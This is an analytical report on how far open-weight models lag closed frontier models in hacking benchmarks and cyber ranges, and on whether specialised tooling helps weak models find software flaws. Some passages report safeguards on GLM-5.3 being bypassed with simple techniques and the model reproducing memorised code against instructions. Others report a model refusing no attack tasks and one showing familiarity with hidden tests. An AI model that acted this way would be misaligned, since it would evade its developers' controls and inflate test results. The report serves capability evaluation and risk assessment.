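AISI grades its short tasks by the experience a human would need. Its comparison of open-weight and closed models uses 70 of these tasks, which include attacking websites, breaking weak cryptography and working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years' experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 expert tasks require more than ten. The grades make the results easy to interpret, but most tasks test only one skill, and because there are only eight expert tasks, each accounts for 12.5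 percentage points of the expert score.

In a capture-the-flag problem, the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Success is easy to check, but every problem is designed to have a solution, while an attacker looking at real software can't be sure it has a vulnerability to exploit.

CyberGym and ExploitBench use flaws from real software. CyberGym has 1,507 old flaws, and the model gets a description of each one and must trigger it to crash the program. ExploitBench has 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It awards up to 16 marks per flaw for increasingly powerful exploits, ending with arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Both benchmarks point the model to the flaw, so neither measures whether the model could find it unaided. ExploitBench also covers only one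 piece of software.

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. It lacks active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts, and its designers built in a path for the attack. A model that completes the range can probably attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it initial access. Completing the range doesn't show that the model could get through a well-defended network unnoticed.

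Nearly all these tests measure the ability to attack. Of the roughly fifteen benchmarks that Epoch AI combined in June, only one, in which models write rules for detecting intruders, is explicitly about defence. The lag in defensive work could be quite different.

### GLM-5.2 on short tasks and long attacks

AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months.

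The gap on short tasks has clearly narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025, but the gap on the range is nearly seven months, which is still within that span. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. If the problem is sustaining long plans, general training on agentic work could improve a model's hacking even if its developer never trained it to hack.

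CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 using largely different tests from AISI's, which supports the four-month figure. CAISI's hacking scale combines ExploitBench and CTF-Archive with two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, while AISI's short tasks come from AISI's own suite. But CAISI's scale includes no cyber range, so it doesn't test the longer lag that AISI found on cyber ranges.

GLM-5.2 matched a model from February but was still well short of the frontier in June. It scored 21% on ExploitBench, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and higher scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. For hacking, CAISI's scores don't support the earlier claim in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2's agentic abilities rival those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

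Lyptus Research put the lag of the earlier GLM-5 at 5.7 months, between AISI's two figures. The Decoder says this came from a study of 291 tasks. The study also found that time horizons doubled every 5.7 months, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as frontier models could, or roughly an hour and a half compared with three hours.

### Kimi K3's average and its best run

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2, and its results depend heavily on what counts as success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the strongest American models averaged 76%. Shen called Kimi K3's figure an overall score, but it comes from ExploitBench alone. The hosting arrangements limited which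 tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of Kimi K3's general hacking ability depends on this one benchmark and has a wide margin of error.

Kimi K3 scored about two fifths as many marks as the leading models when partial credit was counted. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Chance can't explain that difference, because a model that fails all 41 tasks probably has a true success rate below about 7%, and the leading models' rate was 49%. Partial credit therefore understates the gap for an attacker who needs a complete exploit.

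On the cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, far behind the leading models, but one of its ten runs completed the whole attack.

| Model | Available or tested | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 |
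| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest closed models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in AISI's April tests. Anthropic had given selected partners access on 7 April, and Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Based on those dates, the lag between first completions was 100 days, or just over three months. It would be shorter if only publicly available closed models were counted. Kimi K3's average progress was closest to that of Opus 4.6, which was about five months older.

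Neither figure is robust. A model with a 10% chance of completing the range on each run has about a one-in-three chance of failing all ten runs. Had Kimi K3 done so, its lag would still have been growing. The average is less sensitive to a single run, but it depends on the rule for matching models. No model in the table averaged between 16 and 22 steps before Kimi K3. If the match is the first closed model to equal or beat Kimi K3's 17 steps, that model is Mythos Preview, and the lag is again just over three months.

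First completion is the more useful measure for someone asking whether an attack is possible, but it is a poor measure of reliability. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts when AISI first tested it, and that a later version did so in six of ten. The later version also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before. Kimi K3, which completed The Last Ones once, was less reliable on it than either version of Mythos Preview.

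### GLM-5.3 and the Cyber ECI

Z.ai (Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August with a score of 84.5% on CyberGym. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) compares this with 83.8% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to a restricted group of users in June. Two months later, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. They used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from hacking benchmarks.

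Z.ai's special training in finding flaws is one reason both results can be right. Another is that CyberGym can no longer separate the best models. The 0.7-point difference is about ten tasks out of 1,507, which could easily be chance. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague for a model to identify the intended flaw, and suspects that the true ceiling is lower than 95%. A model gets no credit if it crashes the program through a different flaw, and the instructions don't make this rule clear. Anthropic found that frontier models cause a crash more than 95% of the time when crashes through any flaw are counted. Some of the remaining failures may therefore come from models misunderstanding the instructions.

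When Epoch AI introduced the Cyber ECI in June, most of its benchmarks measured how well models build exploits, and the index included several cyber ranges. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score but about 22 points below the average that Shen gives for the strongest American models.

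Other evidence puts GLM-5.3 closer to the frontier of April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as approaching Mythos Preview but not matching it. GLM-5.3's reported ExploitBench score is about 3 points below the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Differences in set-up could explain a gap that small, since GLM-5.2's score differed by almost 3 points between two government reports published in the same month.

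If GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview, its lag at launch would have been a little over four months. Falling just short can add about two months to the measured lag, because Mythos Preview was such a large advance. Epoch AI estimated that it was seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Few closed models were just below it, so an evaluator may have to pair a slightly weaker model with one from February. This may account for much of the difference between Anthropic's comparison and the lag of six to seven months that Lee and Barry found.

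### Whole attacks and remembered code

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack. The model completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

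On the same benchmark, CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. GLM-5.3 solved three of 13 scenarios, or 23%, but that figure is not comparable because a scenario counts as solved even if most attempts at it failed. If GLM-5.3 attempted each scenario equally often and failed the other ten every time, it completed at most 23% of its runs. Provided the scenarios were the same for both models, GLM-5.3 was therefore behind Mythos Preview on long attacks, by an unknown amount.

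Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had inserted into open-source code. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs it gave an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it.

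Remembered code helps someone searching for flaws in popular open-source software, but it would help much less with a company's private code. Scores from open-source tests may therefore overstate what a model can do elsewhere. This doesn't necessarily distort the gap, because Irregular saw closed models use remembered code too.

### Matching the advances of April

In July, AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models could repeat the advances of April. Its December results go a long way towards showing whether they can. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. Those defences included real-time antivirus software, signed network traffic and patched machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos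 5* (2026).

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November, so the lag was four to five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since its July estimate of four to seven months. It also finds that the hacking ability of openly available models has risen.

The time since Mythos Preview is perhaps more informative. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably reached Mythos Preview's level too. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out just under seven months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, and open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to catch up. They evidently sped up as well. Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos Preview's lead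 over the trend has a wide margin of error, but catching up in seven months would fit the old pattern only at the low end, where that lead was three months.

The comparison between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 is still imprecise. On the "Doing Life" range, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 completed two. With so few attempts, the true rates could be from about 7% to 65% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. These results would not be surprising even if Mythos 5 were twice as reliable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, or half as reliable. Neither model completed the hardest range, "Zero Energy", so full completions there don't show which model is more capable.

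Kimi K3.1 Pro had shown signs of familiarity with the hidden tests on a public coding benchmark, but similar familiarity is unlikely to explain its success on ranges that AISI had only just introduced. The model also refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*), but AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

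Mythos 5 represents the closed frontier as of June, and AISI notes that Anthropic has since built a more capable model. How long open-weight models will take to match the newer model is unknown.

### Finding flaws and using them

Results from summer 2026 suggest that open-weight models were closest to the frontier in reproducing known flaws, and further behind in building exploits for them or carrying out whole attacks.

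| Work | Benchmark | Strong open-weight model | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering a known flaw | CyberGym | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Building an exploit from a known flaw | ExploitBench | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Attacking a whole network | The Last Ones | Kimi K3: 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps on average |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because CyberGym is nearly saturated and gives the model a description of each flaw. In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so the best evidence on discovery comes from real software.

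That evidence shows how many vulnerabilities models can find, but not how far apart the models are in capability. Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, and SC Media says 1,097 of those vulnerabilities were of medium or high severity. Anthropic's partners had earlier produced a similar surge with Mythos Preview. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

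The software library curl gives a better comparison, because its maintainers had already used several AI tools to check the code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. This is only one project, and perhaps few flaws remained, but the result fits the view that older models were already good at discovery. The startup AISLE's claim that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview also fits this view.

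Frontier models seem to have a clearer advantage in telling real flaws from false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to their skill at building exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Suppose two models each find ten real flaws, but one also raises five false alarms and the other raises 90. Someone must then check 15 reports from the first model and 100 from the second. A model that is weak at building exploits can therefore be much less useful, even if it finds just as many real flaws.

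The evidence that open-weight models lag further on long attacks is mixed. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern, with a lag of nearly seven months on The Last Ones and four months on short tasks, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only four to five months behind on harder ranges. Timing probably explains much of the large score gap in July, because closed frontier models had just improved sharply on long attacks and open-weight models had not yet followed.

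### How much time defenders get

Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

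The hacking ability available to attackers may also rise more suddenly than the capability lag suggests. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Attackers who cannot bypass a closed model's safeguards cannot use its full hacking ability, so the ability available to them rises mainly when a stronger open-weight model is released. Between June and November, it rose from roughly the closed frontier's February level to its June level.

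## Can specialised tooling make up for a weaker model in cybersecurity?

Most of the hacking tests described so far put models in fairly general scaffolds. Security companies build more specialised tooling, which chooses the code to examine, supplies background on it and checks the results. If this tooling helps weak models more than strong ones, an open-weight model in a good system could do frontier-level security work before its test scores reach the frontier. There is mixed evidence of this for finding flaws, and hardly any evidence for building exploits.

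### The case for the system

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Within two days, Stanislav Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", using "moat" to mean a lasting advantage over competitors.

Fort divides the work into five stages:

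- scanning a large codebase for places worth examining
- detecting a flaw in the right piece of code
- triage, which means separating real flaws from false alarms and judging how serious they are
- writing a fix
- constructing an exploit

Fort argues that these stages need very different amounts of intelligence. A model's price, its speed and the security knowledge built into the tooling also matter. A cheap model can read every file in a project, while the user of an expensive one has to guess which files to check. He points out that Anthropic also used a system, in which Claude ranked each project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and findings were checked by seeing whether they crashed the program.

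Both sides have a commercial interest in the question. Fort founded the security startup AISLE, which, The Next Web reports, sells a scanner that customers can run on their own machines. Anthropic sells access to the model. Fort concedes, however, that building exploits may depend more on a frontier model.

### AISLE's test in April

Fort tested his argument on flaws that Anthropic had publicised, including a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker take over a machine through its file-sharing service. He showed eight small or cheap models the vulnerable function and explained where the function's input came from. All eight detected the flaw in a single reply, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token.

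The same models performed very differently on a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, a related system. The table gives Fort's grades for that flaw and the models' results in a later test, in which he gave them the fixed version of the FreeBSD function.

| Model | Analysis of the OpenBSD flaw | Recognised the fixed FreeBSD code as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 runs |
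| Kimi K2 | A− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | – |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 |

Fort concludes that no model is consistently the best for security work, because the ranking changes from task to task. But each OpenBSD grade comes from a single reply, so chance may account for some of the changes.

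*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, objects that the test skipped the hardest part. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a whole program and asked it to find a vulnerability, whereas Fort gave his models the relevant function. For OpenBSD, his prompt also told them to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the models would find by themselves, but says that a well-designed system would isolate the code anyway. That is a fair answer about the function, since software can split any program into functions, but it is less convincing about the hint, because a system that doesn't know about the flaw would have to come up with the right hint for it.

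The models also only described how an attack might work. None of them came up with the method Mythos Preview used to get round a limit on the attack's size. Several proposed alternatives, but Fort did not test them.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, ran a stricter version of the test. It gave five models the whole file containing each of two flaws and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. No model gave a fully correct account of either flaw in eight attempts. When given only the FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the nature of the flaw every time. The improvement evidently came mostly from isolating the code. Fort can cite this as evidence that the system matters, though his critics can also use it to argue that he had already done the hard part by choosing which code to show the models.

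### False alarms

A reader noticed that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability after the code was fixed, so Fort reran the test on the fixed code with more models and published the results. Six models had three runs each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of those 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both the vulnerable and the fixed code.

False alarms matter so much because nearly all code is safe. Take a codebase of 10,000 functions, five of which have a real flaw, and a model that detects all five. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check each report, the work depends almost entirely on how often the model flags safe code:

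| False-alarm rate | False reports | Real flaws among all reports | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,670 hours |
| 10% | about 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 335 hours |
| 1% | about 100 | 1 in 21 | 35 hours |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 5 in 6 | 2 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the model is almost useless even though it finds every flaw. Three correct runs cannot show where in this table a model belongs, because a model that wrongly flags safe code half the time would still pass three checks in a row one time in eight. To establish a rate below 1%, a tester would need to run the model on about 300 different safe functions with no false alarms.

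Tooling can reduce false alarms by checking each report again, but only if the errors vary from one check to the next. Ten independent checks that each removed half of the false reports would cut 5,000 to about five. But three of the six models made the same mistake on the fixed code in all three runs, so rerunning them would have removed very little. Repeated checks also discard real flaws: if each check keeps 90% of them, only 35% remain after ten. A different kind of check, such as running the program to see whether it crashes, is more useful than repeating the check with the same model.

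### Scanning a whole codebase

Fort answered the main objection by scanning two operating-system kernels, the core programs that control a computer. *System Over Model* describes the simple three-step scanner he built for this. A cheap model writes a security briefing on each file, a second request uses the briefing to look for flaws, and several rounds of triage are meant to eliminate false alarms. The model cannot run code or plan its own search.

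The scanner used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that series, to check about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, and hundreds of findings remained after triage. Fort and his colleagues examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings using coding assistants. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed at least one by the time Fort published. FreeBSD's security team was investigating another, a memory flaw about 26 years old. All the scans and benchmark runs cost less than $100 in total.

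A cheap model can therefore find real flaws without anyone pointing it to the right function. The scan's false-alarm rate is unknown because most of the findings went unreviewed. The $100 also leaves out the work of the people and of the coding assistants, which probably ran on stronger models. Fort says the scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws AISLE has found. It reliably detected only a handful of AISLE's earlier discoveries in OpenSSL, the encryption software that protects much of the web.

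GPT-OSS-20b wrongly flagged the fixed FreeBSD code as flawed in all three of its earlier runs, but passed all three inside the scanner. It also missed the real flaw in one of three scanner runs, after finding it every time before. Fewer false alarms for slightly fewer detections is usually a good trade. However, the tasks differ, since the scanner worked on a file of 1,653 lines instead of one function.

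Fort and Semgrep also both tested GPT-5.4. It found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with Fort's scanner, but with Semgrep's simple prompt it made the right function its main finding in only two of eight runs. This suggests that the tooling helped a strong model as well, though the evidence is limited because there were so few runs and Fort had tuned his prompts for memory errors, which include this flaw.

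An outside test shows how noisy such a scanner can be. For clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who teaches a course on these methods ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with Gemma 4 31B. Only one of its 30 findings was a real defect, and it wasn't the known flaw, which the model had dismissed by citing a safety check that did not exist. Gemma caught the flaw every time when the researcher repeated that step 17 times, so the miss was bad luck, but the false alarms remained a problem.

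The researcher then added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw. This cut the 30 findings to five, and in a separate check the stage kept the known flaw in all five runs. Findings from GPT-OSS-20b fell similarly, from 21 to four. These results support Fort's view that tooling can make a weak model much more useful. But the researcher designed the stage after reading the false alarms it removed, so it may work less well on other code. It is also unclear from the write-up whether the one real defect was among the five remaining findings.

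### AISLE's record and Mythos Preview's

AISLE also points to its confirmed discoveries. Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that OpenSSL disclosed 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities in three security releases between September 2025 and April 2026, and that AISLE had found 20 of them. In the April release, OpenSSL credited AISLE with five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. In FreeBSD, Fort counts three vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic. In curl, AISLE has at least five confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with one from Mythos Preview.

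AISLE's record is good evidence that a skilled team can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence of how AISLE's system compares with Mythos Preview, since most of the OpenSSL discoveries came before Anthropic announced its model, and nobody has published how much effort either company put into each project. It is also little evidence about weak models, because Fort writes that AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

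Others have reached similar conclusions with their own tooling. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer of IronCurtain, an open-source framework, reports finding new flaws in widely used software with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1.

Mythos Preview's record is much larger. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic had collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from 281 open-source projects by 22 May 2026. Outside security firms had checked 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that the model also found the bugs behind 271 of the 423 security fixes Firefox made in April.

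If 90.8% of reports are real, there is about one false report for every ten real ones. In the codebase with five flaws in 10,000 functions, that would mean a false-alarm rate of about 0.005%, far lower than Fort's small models have demonstrated. But the figure describes Anthropic's whole system, including its filters, and the firms may not have checked a random sample. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many false alarms the model raises before filtering. (Its author, Bruce Schneier, advises AISLE, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*) At the same false-alarm rate, a smaller share of reports will be real in code with fewer remaining flaws, which may help explain Mythos Preview's poor result on curl.

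The internet company Cloudflare made a more direct comparison by running other frontier models in the same tooling as Mythos Preview. The other models found "a fair number" of the same flaws. Mythos Preview stood out because it could also write and run code to prove that a flaw was real. This fits Fort's distinction between detecting flaws, which is a widely available capability, and building exploits, which is less so. However, skill at building exploits also helps with triage.

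### Does good tooling narrow the gap?

If specialised tooling improved every model equally, it would make open-weight models more useful without bringing them closer to the frontier. The best evidence on this comes from a search of about 150 files of a production system whose flaws were not public at the time. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) used Vercel's open-source scanner to run four models with a minimal prompt, then with an engineered one that explained what to look for, how to rate severity and how to avoid false alarms. The numbers are averages of two runs.

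| Model | Confirmed flaws: minimal prompt | Confirmed flaws: engineered prompt | False or unconfirmed reports | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 10% → 7% | $100 → $108 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 18% → 11% | $6 → $20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 13% → 28% | $13 → $71 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 21 | 32% → 21% | $0.12 → $0.22 |

With the engineered prompt, the open-weight GLM-5.1 found 83% as many flaws as GPT-5.5, up from 38%. Composer-2.5, a cheap closed model from Cursor, overtook GPT-5.5 in total flaws found, although GPT-5.5 still found more of those rated high or critical. Gemma, the smallest model, improved by over 60% but still trailed GPT-5.5 by about 65 flaws, almost as many as before. Good instructions apparently help most when a model is capable enough to carry them out.

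GLM-5.1's gain came with many more false alarms. With the engineered prompt, it produced about 28 false or unconfirmed reports per run, against about 6 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.1 cost less to run, at $0.99 per confirmed flaw against $1.25 for GPT-5.5, but its extra false reports make it more expensive overall once checking a report costs more than about $0.80. If a security engineer's time costs $50 per report, the total is about $71 per confirmed flaw with GLM-5.1 and $55 with GPT-5.5.

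More tooling did not always help. Galea Curmi and Wilde also gave the models an automatically generated map of how the program's parts connect. Their headline result weights flaws by severity and compares the engineered prompt plus the map with the minimal prompt alone. Gemma gained 86%, GLM-5.1 36%, Composer-2.5 20% and GPT-5.5 only 2%. But adding the map to the engineered prompt increased the number of confirmed flaws only for Gemma. For GLM-5.1, the number fell from 71.5 to 42.

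It isn't certain that GPT-5.5 gained less because it was the stronger model. It ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, while GLM-5.1 and Gemma ran in a minimal one, which may have left them more room to improve. GPT-5.5 still had flaws left to find, since all the models that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested on this code found 265 between them. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 21 files of C and C++ code, the map helped each model find one or two more flaws, so the gaps barely changed.

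Two other tests suggest that better tooling can lift stronger models as much as weaker ones, or more. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, asked models to construct an input that would make a real program reach a particular piece of code, an important skill in finding flaws. They ran five Chinese models in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a generic scaffold:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Claude Code | Gain |
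|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 35% | 14 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 10% | 42% | 32 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4% | 35% | 31 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 2% | 23% | 22 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0% | 30% | 30 points |

Every model did much better in Claude Code, but the gap between the best and the worst narrowed only slightly, from 21 points to 18. The ranking changed considerably, with DeepSeek V4 Pro falling from first to joint second. Tooling specialised for one model gave no advantage here, as Kimi K2.6 solved 17% of the tasks in Moonshot AI's own Kimi Code, half as many as in Claude Code. Shi and colleagues ran each task only once per combination of model and tool, and included none of the leading American models.

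The other test comes from Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). It covers one type of flaw, which lets a user see someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. The share of known flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds. Sol found 25% with just a standard prompt, and the best result in the test was 72%. If Sol achieved that result in Semgrep's own system, the tooling almost tripled a frontier model's score. Frontier models can therefore still gain a lot from tooling on some tasks.

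Semgrep concludes that the scaffold is "a bigger lever than the model". Its figures don't quite support this, since results also varied more than fivefold between models given only a standard prompt, from 7% to 38%. Mythos found 14% of the flaws, but this is even weaker evidence about the model. Semgrep could use it only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many other kinds of flaw, and scored it by a different method from the rest.

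The scoring method can matter as much as the tooling. In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported an F1 score of 39% for GLM-5.2. F1 combines the share of known flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. In August, Semgrep gave the same model 27% on what it calls its standard data set. The June test compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code on one type of flaw, but it led Sivesind (2026) to write in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding".

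Good tooling also does not remove every difference between models. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models* describes the company's attempt to reproduce Mythos Preview's discoveries with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both running in the same open-source coding agent, opencode. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced the subtle OpenBSD flaw in three of three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Opus 4.6 had missed the same flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts, which suggests that an agent can draw out an ability that a simple prompt misses, though Vidoc may also have supplied more guidance.

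### Systems that combine models

Different models often find different flaws, so a system that uses several can beat any one of them. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared 24 combinations of model and scaffold on their production system, running each twice. GLM-5.3 found the most flaws, 160 of the 265 (60%). Another 38 flaws were each found by only one model. Running the same model a second time also raised its total by 10% to 47%.

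Open-weight models did well in this comparison. GLM-5.3 averaged 121 confirmed flaws per run, against 95 for GPT-5.6 Sol at the same cost per flaw, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model found 96. However, 15% of GLM-5.3's reports were false or unconfirmed, against 6% of Sol's. The comparison also covered only one codebase and did not include Mythos. Galea Curmi and Wilde found Kimi K3 13% behind Sol, but it scored only half as much as Sol on Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, which uses the same scanner on other code.

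A small model can also handle code that its owner will not send to an outside company. In *Beyond Fable*, the security firm SRLabs reports testing a Qwen model with about 3 billion active parameters on a laptop. For two applications, the model listed about as many findings as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, including some that the larger models had missed, though the number of real flaws among the findings may differ. SRLabs recommends using the small model alongside frontier models that are not shown the source code.

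The idea of combining language models with other security tools predates Mythos Preview. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find, prove and repair flaws without human help. Galea Curmi and Wilde report that the competing systems found most of the flaws the organisers had planted, and 18 real ones in open-source software. The contest showed that such systems could work with the models of 2025. But each team built its own system, so the results don't show how much the models contributed and how much the tooling did.

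Conventional tools without a language model do much worse, at least on the flaws that AI finds. AISLE's *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code* describes a test on 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE had discovered with an AI system, a choice that favoured AI. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best of several small models, found 68% when told which file to examine, while the best conventional scanner found 12%.

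### Testing every model with every scaffold

Many of the tests above changed the model and the tooling together, or tried new tooling on weak models alone. Neither approach can show whether tooling narrows the gap. In each of these invented cases, the weak model improves:

| Result | Weak model | Strong model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling helps the weak model more | 20% → 50% | 60% → 70% | 40 → 20 points |
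| Tooling helps both equally | 20% → 40% | 60% → 80% | 40 → 40 points |
| Tooling helps the strong model more | 20% → 30% | 60% → 90% | 40 → 60 points |

A company that tested only the weak model could report a success in all three cases. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to run every model in every scaffold (a crossed design), several times each. The evaluator can then separate the effects of the model, the scaffold and the particular pair, as Bulut did for agents' ability. The claim that tooling makes up for a weaker model is about the pair effect, or interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, also separates out the variation between repeated runs.

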